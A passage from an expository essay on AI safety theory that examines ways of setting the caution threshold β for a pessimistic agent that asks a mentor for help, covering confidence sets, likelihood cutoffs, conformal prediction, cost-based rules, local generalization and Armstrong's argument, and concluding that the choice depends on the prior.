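
where s runs over the possible states of the world, u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome in state s, and σ(f) is the stakes. In the version that Hill studies in detail, the stakes depend on the worst outcome that the option could have.

The plausible set for a higher β also contains the sets for lower values, so a designer could apply Hill's rule and use a higher β for a nuclear plant than for a garden. But the designer would still have to choose D. Hill proves that two people can have the same utilities and the same confidence in every probability judgement but use different sets, because the one with the larger sets is more averse to acting without confidence. In this theory D is a taste, like a dislike of financial risk, and neither person is making a mistake. Hill suggests that a decision-maker might use a 99.9% confidence interval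 for a nuclear installation and a 95% interval for a smelting plant, but these figures only illustrate the rule. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, later defended the approach as a guide to policy under severe uncertainty. That defence supports taking confidence into account, but it doesn't establish how much confidence to require.

Measuring stakes is also a problem when an agent has a rich collection of models, because for every action, some model predicts zero reward forever. If the worst possible outcome determines the stakes, then every decision has the highest possible stakes, even a trivial one such as whether to water the garden. The rule then gives the same β for every decision, which is no different from using a fixed β.

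Hill mentions other measures, such as the probability of an outcome below some limit, calculated with either the smallest or the largest set in the series. Neither set works for the weedkiller. If the smallest set contains only the two models in which spraying goes fairly well, the stakes look low, so the agent uses a small set and sprays. The largest set contains a model in which blight ends all reward whatever the agent does, so the stakes look high for every action. The agent can recognize the weedkiller in particular as a high-stakes choice only if it already takes seriously a model in which the weedkiller is dangerous.

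### Letting the evidence decide

Another approach is to keep every model that the data have not ruled out. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, do this for learners who know that they don't fully understand how their data arise. In one example, a learner draws balls from a series of urns, each containing five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn, and a coin toss decided whether that colour was black or white. A different administrator chooses the other four balls in each urn and must include at least one of each colour. The learner can hope to find out the colour of the fixed ball but not what the next administrator will do.

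The learner considers many theories of how the past urns were filled. After each draw, a theory counts as plausible if the probability it gives the observed draws is at least z times the probability the best theory gives them. With z = 0.1 and three black balls in the first five draws, the plausible probabilities that the fixed ball is black range from 0.4 to 0.8. This is the fit rule without a complexity penalty. The learner repeats the test after every draw, so a theory that fails after one draw can become plausible again after a later one, whereas Sunehag and Hutter's agent never takes back a model it has dropped.

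In simple cases, z corresponds to the significance level of a standard statistical test. A 5% test gives z = 0.147 and a 1% test gives z = 0.036. A designer could adopt one of these conventions to get a definite cutoff, but the convention is somewhat arbitrary. Epstein and Schneider treat z as a free parameter that describes how willing the learner is to reinterpret the past, and they say they have no set of axioms from which their model follows. Wang, Gilboa and Minardi (2024), in *Likelihood Regions*, give axioms for rules of this kind. They start from the theories a person selects and ask when those selections look as if the person had a statistical model in mind and kept the theories with high likelihood. They describe selections a person has already made and don't recommend how many theories to keep.

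Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, let the amount of data determine the size of the set. They study investors who have one working model of the economy but suspect that it is slightly wrong. Such investors want decisions that also work well under any alternative that is hard to distinguish from the working model. The measure of difficulty is the detection error probability, the average chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of the two models:

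$$\text{detection error} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(1,\ell)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the working model, and E is the average over data generated by the working model. Suppose the working model is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The detection error is about 16% after 100 tosses and 0.07% after 1,000. A designer who keeps every alternative with an error of at least 5% would keep the biased coin after 100 tosses but drop it after 1,000.

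This is an appealing way to set a cutoff because people have some feel for what a 5% chance of error means and because the set shrinks as data accumulate. Anderson and colleagues use it to judge how much of the extra return on risky investments could reasonably come from investors' doubts about their models. The method works because a wrong model of the economy makes slightly wrong predictions every month.

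A doom model makes no wrong predictions until its event happens. After ten years of watering and weeding, hypotheses about the garden compare with the true model as follows.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the record, relative to the true model | Chance of error in telling it from the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Watering kills half the plants each time | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The first use of the weedkiller ends all reward | 1 | 50% |
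| The first use of a red watering can ends all reward | 1 | 50% |
| All reward ends tomorrow, whatever anyone does | 1 | 50% |

A doom model of the true model matches it on everything observed so far but predicts that reward will end at some later step. No test on the data so far can tell the two apart better than a coin toss, which is wrong 50% of the time, and more ordinary experience before that step would not help. A rule that depends only on fit must therefore keep the true model and all its doom models or reject them all. If it keeps them and the agent's list of models is rich, one of them predicts that reward ends at the very next step, so the agent always asks its mentor. No choice of z prevents this, because even at z = 1, where only the best-fitting models survive, the best model's doom versions fit equally well.

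Setting the threshold by how easily the data from an action would distinguish the models leads to the opposite extreme. Real rewards are never zero in Cohen and Hutter's setting, so the first reward after spraying would show with certainty whether the weedkiller's doom model was right. A rule that ignores easily detected errors would therefore ignore that model and let the agent spray. It would also ignore the doom model for every other event that an action could cause.

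To keep the model that predicts disaster from the weedkiller and drop the one that predicts disaster tomorrow, the rule must depend on something besides fit to the data. A complexity penalty would separate them, but it amounts to a prior.

### Calibrating on past cases

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into a set of outcomes that contains the correct one in a chosen share of cases. A hospital might have a program that assigns probabilities to diagnoses, and records of 1,000 past patients. The hospital lists every diagnosis whose probability is above a cutoff, and chooses the cutoff so that the list would have included the correct diagnosis for about 950 of those patients. If the next patient comes from the same population, the list will include the correct diagnosis with about 95% probability, even if the program's probabilities are poor.

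Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that such sets suit a certain kind of cautious decision-maker. Suppose a doctor wants to maximize the utility that a treatment policy guarantees with 95% probability, a measure known in finance as value at risk. If the doctor knows only that the sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, no policy has a better guarantee than choosing the treatment with the best worst case among the listed diagnoses. They also show that the doctor loses nothing by working with sets, because the best policy for value at risk is always a worst-case choice within some well-designed collection of sets.

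This is a strong argument for choosing by the worst case in a limited set, as the pessimistic agent does, but it gives less support to how that agent builds its set. The best prediction sets depend on the decision-maker's utilities, and in general no cutoff on a single score produces them. The best set for a 1% risk may not contain the best set for a 5% risk. Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its models by weight alone and adds them in that order, regardless of the decision. The comparison is loose, because a prediction set contains outcomes and the plausible set contains models, but it suggests that a single ranking can be wasteful.

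As in the safety theorem, the user has to choose the acceptable risk. Value at risk also ignores how bad the excluded outcomes are. At a 5% risk level, a treatment that kills 4% of patients can have the same value as one that gives 4% of patients a headache. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If one patient in a hundred has a rare disease that the sets never list, the sets can still be right 99% of the time.

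These problems are manageable if the user chooses a small enough risk and has enough records. Unprecedented events are a larger obstacle because conformal prediction assumes that past and future cases come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a million cases without a disaster give 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below about three in a million. An agent that makes a million decisions and must keep its lifetime risk under 1% needs a rate below about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about 300 million cases without a disaster.

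Even with that many cases, the designer would learn nothing about the first use of a weedkiller, because the records come from days on which nobody sprayed. A day on which the agent sprays is not drawn from the same distribution. More generally, an agent that starts to choose its own actions changes the kind of situation it meets. Calibration can show that the plausible set is reliable about watering, and the designer may reasonably trust it there, but the threshold matters most when the agent is about to do something the records don't cover.

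### Weighing harm against the cost of asking

A designer could also put a price on both kinds of failure. Suppose a query costs $1 of the mentor's time, a disaster costs $1 billion, and the mentor would avoid the disaster. Asking is then worthwhile whenever

$$p \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 > \$1$$

where p is the probability that the agent's own action causes the disaster. The agent should ask if p is above one in a billion. This cutoff comes from the costs, and two designers who agree about the costs will agree about it.

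But this cutoff applies to the probability of disaster, p, which the agent has to get from its models. If the true model has nearly all the weight and a single doom model predicts the disaster, p is about c_E. With a prior based on program length, a doom model that takes 20 extra bits to describe gives a probability of about one in a million, so the agent asks. One that takes 40 extra bits gives about one in a trillion, so the agent goes ahead. Even when the costs fix the cutoff, whether the agent asks still depends on the prior weights, which the designer doesn't have.

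If the designer does trust the weights, β is unnecessary. In the garden, the two models in which spraying works add 0.16 to its expected value, and the model that predicts poisoned soil has a weight of 0.11. Spraying is therefore worthwhile unless the loss in that model exceeds about 1.5, which is more than the value of a perfect garden. A designer who considers poisoned soil ten times worse than that could set β to 0.9 to stop the agent from spraying, but it would be simpler to tell the agent how bad poisoned soil is and let it average over its models. Averaging would also give the right answer for the next decision, whereas a β that works for the weedkiller may be too high or too low for a new fertiliser.

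The Golden Handcuffs agent works roughly this way, with L as the penalty for a disaster, and it relies on the same weights.

The remaining reason to use β is that the designer doubts the weights, but then the expected costs are doubtful too. The designer could consider several priors and choose the β with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them, but would then have to decide which priors to include. A legitimate probability distribution can give the weedkiller's doom model almost all the weight or almost none. Excluding the extreme priors requires a cutoff, which is the original problem again with priors in place of world-models.

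### Assuming that knowledge carries over

The proposals so far are attempts to find a cutoff without further assumptions about the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* instead assumes local generalization, meaning that the mentor's advice carries over between similar states. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

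A simplified example shows how the assumption can replace a guess about prior weights. Suppose each situation in the garden has a position from 0 to 1, and using the mentor's advice from a distance d away costs at most 2d in reward. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.1 can then let the agent act alone whenever it has advice from within 0.05, and have it ask otherwise. The agent will ask at most 20 times, because 20 sections of length 0.05 cover the whole scale and each needs only one piece of advice. The tolerated loss therefore determines both the cutoff and the limit on queries.

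The assumption of local generalization directly rules out many doom models that the evidence could not. One such model predicts that watering for the thousandth time ends all reward. It fits the first 999 waterings perfectly, so data from them cannot count against it. But if the thousandth day closely resembles the 999th, and the mentor's advice to water was good on the 999th, local generalization implies that watering on the thousandth cannot be disastrous.

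This approach can require far more queries when situations have many relevant features. If each situation in the example has ten features instead of one, and distance means the largest difference in any feature, the limit rises from 20 queries to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The paper's bound on regret also gets worse with more features. With n features and T timesteps, it grows in proportion to T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret per step falls below 0.1 after 10,000 steps for one feature, but only after 10²² steps for ten.

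The designer also has to choose the measure of distance. A bottle of water and a bottle of clear weedkiller may look almost identical to a camera. If the measure is based on the image, the two bottles will be close together, and the agent would pour either one on the plants. Giving weight to the label would separate them, but the designer has to know beforehand that labels matter. With a poor measure, the guarantee may be false unless the allowed loss per unit of distance is enormous, which would make it useless.

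Even so, local generalization is easier to examine than a prior weight. A designer can test in ordinary situations whether advice carries over at small distances, and can ask an expert whether two situations are alike, but has no similar way to check whether the true model has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. When only a few features of a situation matter and experts know which ones, a cutoff on distance seems better justified than a cutoff on posterior weight. But it helps less with unforeseen failures, because nobody knows which features to compare.

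### Why the choice comes back to the prior

All these difficulties arise because the prior alone sets the ratio c_E, and no observation changes it before the event happens. This ratio determines how seriously the agent takes a doom model compared with the true model. Under a prior based on program length, each additional bit halves a model's prior weight, but the number of bits depends on the programming language, so this prior doesn't give c_E an objective value.

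Suppose two designers build the same agent with different languages. In the first language, it takes 20 extra bits to single out the first use of the weedkiller and 40 to single out the first use of a red watering can. In the second, the numbers are reversed. Both agents are certain of everything else, and both designers exclude models with a relative weight below 2⁻³⁰. The first agent refuses to spray but picks up the red can, and the second sprays but refuses the can, even though they have seen the same ten years of gardening and agree about every observation.

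Two languages can differ only so much in the weight they give a model, but the limit is loose. If a 200-bit program can translate either language into the other, a doom model's weight can differ by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

When Cohen and colleagues introduce such a prior for their imitator, they note that there are "no clear desiderata when choosing a language" and that one could also choose among logics of different power for writing the programs. They therefore do not regard program length as a solution to the problem of priors, the philosophical question of which probabilities to start from.

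One might object that the agent does have evidence about new things in general. Suppose it has seen a thousand first occurrences, such as the first frost and the first use of a rake, and none did harm. If it treats these as draws from one population with an unknown rate of danger, and starts with every rate equally likely, the probability that the next new thing is dangerous is 1 in 1,002. The agent can then estimate the weedkiller's danger without appealing to programming languages.

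This is a sensible way to reason, and people probably do something similar. But it depends on grouping the weedkiller with rakes rather than with poisons, and the harmless record doesn't show which grouping is right. The record is also biased. If a dangerous first occurrence would have destroyed the garden or the agent, any agent still gardening has seen only harmless ones, however dangerous new things are on average.

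### Armstrong's case against a single setting

In his 2020 post *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Stuart Armstrong discusses pessimistic agents and quantilizers, which choose at random among some top share of their options instead of taking the best one. Designers use such methods because the score an agent maximises only approximates what people want. Raising the score moderately may help people, but if it is pushed to an extreme, it may no longer reflect their interests.

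According to Armstrong, only the extremes of caution are well understood. An agent with no caution is an ordinary maximiser, while with complete caution a pessimist does nothing new and a quantilizer acts at random. Designers can expect some intermediate setting to be better than either extreme, but they don't know how performance changes between them.

Armstrong compares two possible graphs of how real performance varies with the setting. In one, performance peaks at a certain value and drops steeply just beyond it. In the other, a wide range of settings does about equally well, and trouble starts at a different point. A setting that suits one world can therefore fail in the other, and at present both worlds may be possible. The curve could also have several peaks. The designer cannot draw the correct graph without a full definition of what people want, and with one there would be no need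 to hold the agent back. Armstrong concludes that "there is no principled way" to choose either parameter and considers β even harder to interpret than the quantilizer's share.

Armstrong also describes an agent that unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether a cautious agent should press it depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can sometimes handle this example by asking its mentor. If a launch may be under way, and the plausible set contains both a model in which pressing the button is fatal and one in which leaving it alone is fatal, then every option has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent asks. That is reasonable if the mentor knows more about the button and there is time to answer. But if β admits only one of these models, the agent acts on it without asking, and the button has no track record that could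 help a designer decide which models β should admit.

One reader replied that if critical values exist, they should show up as a large gap in the numbers the agent uses to sort its options. A pessimistic agent could similarly cut off its list of models at the point where the weights suddenly drop. That might work for a short list in which three models share nearly all the weight. It is less promising for a prior based on program length, because any given model has others only a few bits longer, so the weights can decline in small steps. A gap would also show only that the models below it are much less probable than those above, and a doom model far below the gap can still be the one that matters.

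Armstrong's argument is informal, since the graphs are hypothetical and nobody has measured them for a real agent. He promises a sequel on how to choose a suitable value for the parameter, so he did not think the problem was hopeless.

### The argument that no principled setting is known

The behaviour of doom models leads to a more specific argument, which does not depend on unknown graphs:

1. An agent with a rich list of models has to take some doom models seriously and ignore others. If it takes all of them seriously, it always asks its mentor. If it ignores all of them, they cannot protect it from unprecedented disasters.
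2. Until their events happen, all the doom models of the true world fit the history exactly as well as the true model does.
3. A rule that uses only fit therefore cannot separate them. The designer has to add something else, such as prior weights, a measure of distance between situations, or a list of dangers to watch for.
4. None of the proposals above gives a standard for choosing this addition that a designer could apply to a danger nobody has thought of.

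The first three steps are close to a proof for an agent with a rich list of models. The fourth is an observation about existing proposals, and a new idea could overturn it, for example a convincing reason to prefer one programming language or a measure of similarity that works across many kinds of disaster. The argument also applies to agents that start with very few assumptions. An agent for a narrow task may have a well-justified threshold if engineers know the main dangers and have data on them.

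*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a problem like the earlier choice between two doors to argue that every meaningful guarantee must rest on some assumption, for example that mistakes are reversible, that the agent knows in advance what is safe, or that it can get outside help. This impossibility result is about performance, and it leaves open whether a rule could fix β for an agent that has a mentor. Cohen and Hutter's paper and Armstrong's post don't prove that such a rule is impossible either.

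To prove that, one would first have to define a principled rule. A natural requirement is that the agent's decisions should not depend on the programming language. For any two unprecedented events, one language can make the first much simpler to describe than the second, and another can do the reverse. A rule that leads to the same decisions in every language therefore cannot use simplicity to treat one event as a greater danger than the other. This is only a sketch of a theorem, and a designer could reject the requirement, since some languages seem more natural than others. A language with a one-bit instruction for "the first use of the weedkiller" would look contrived to almost anyone, but nobody has turned that impression into a rule precise enough to set β.
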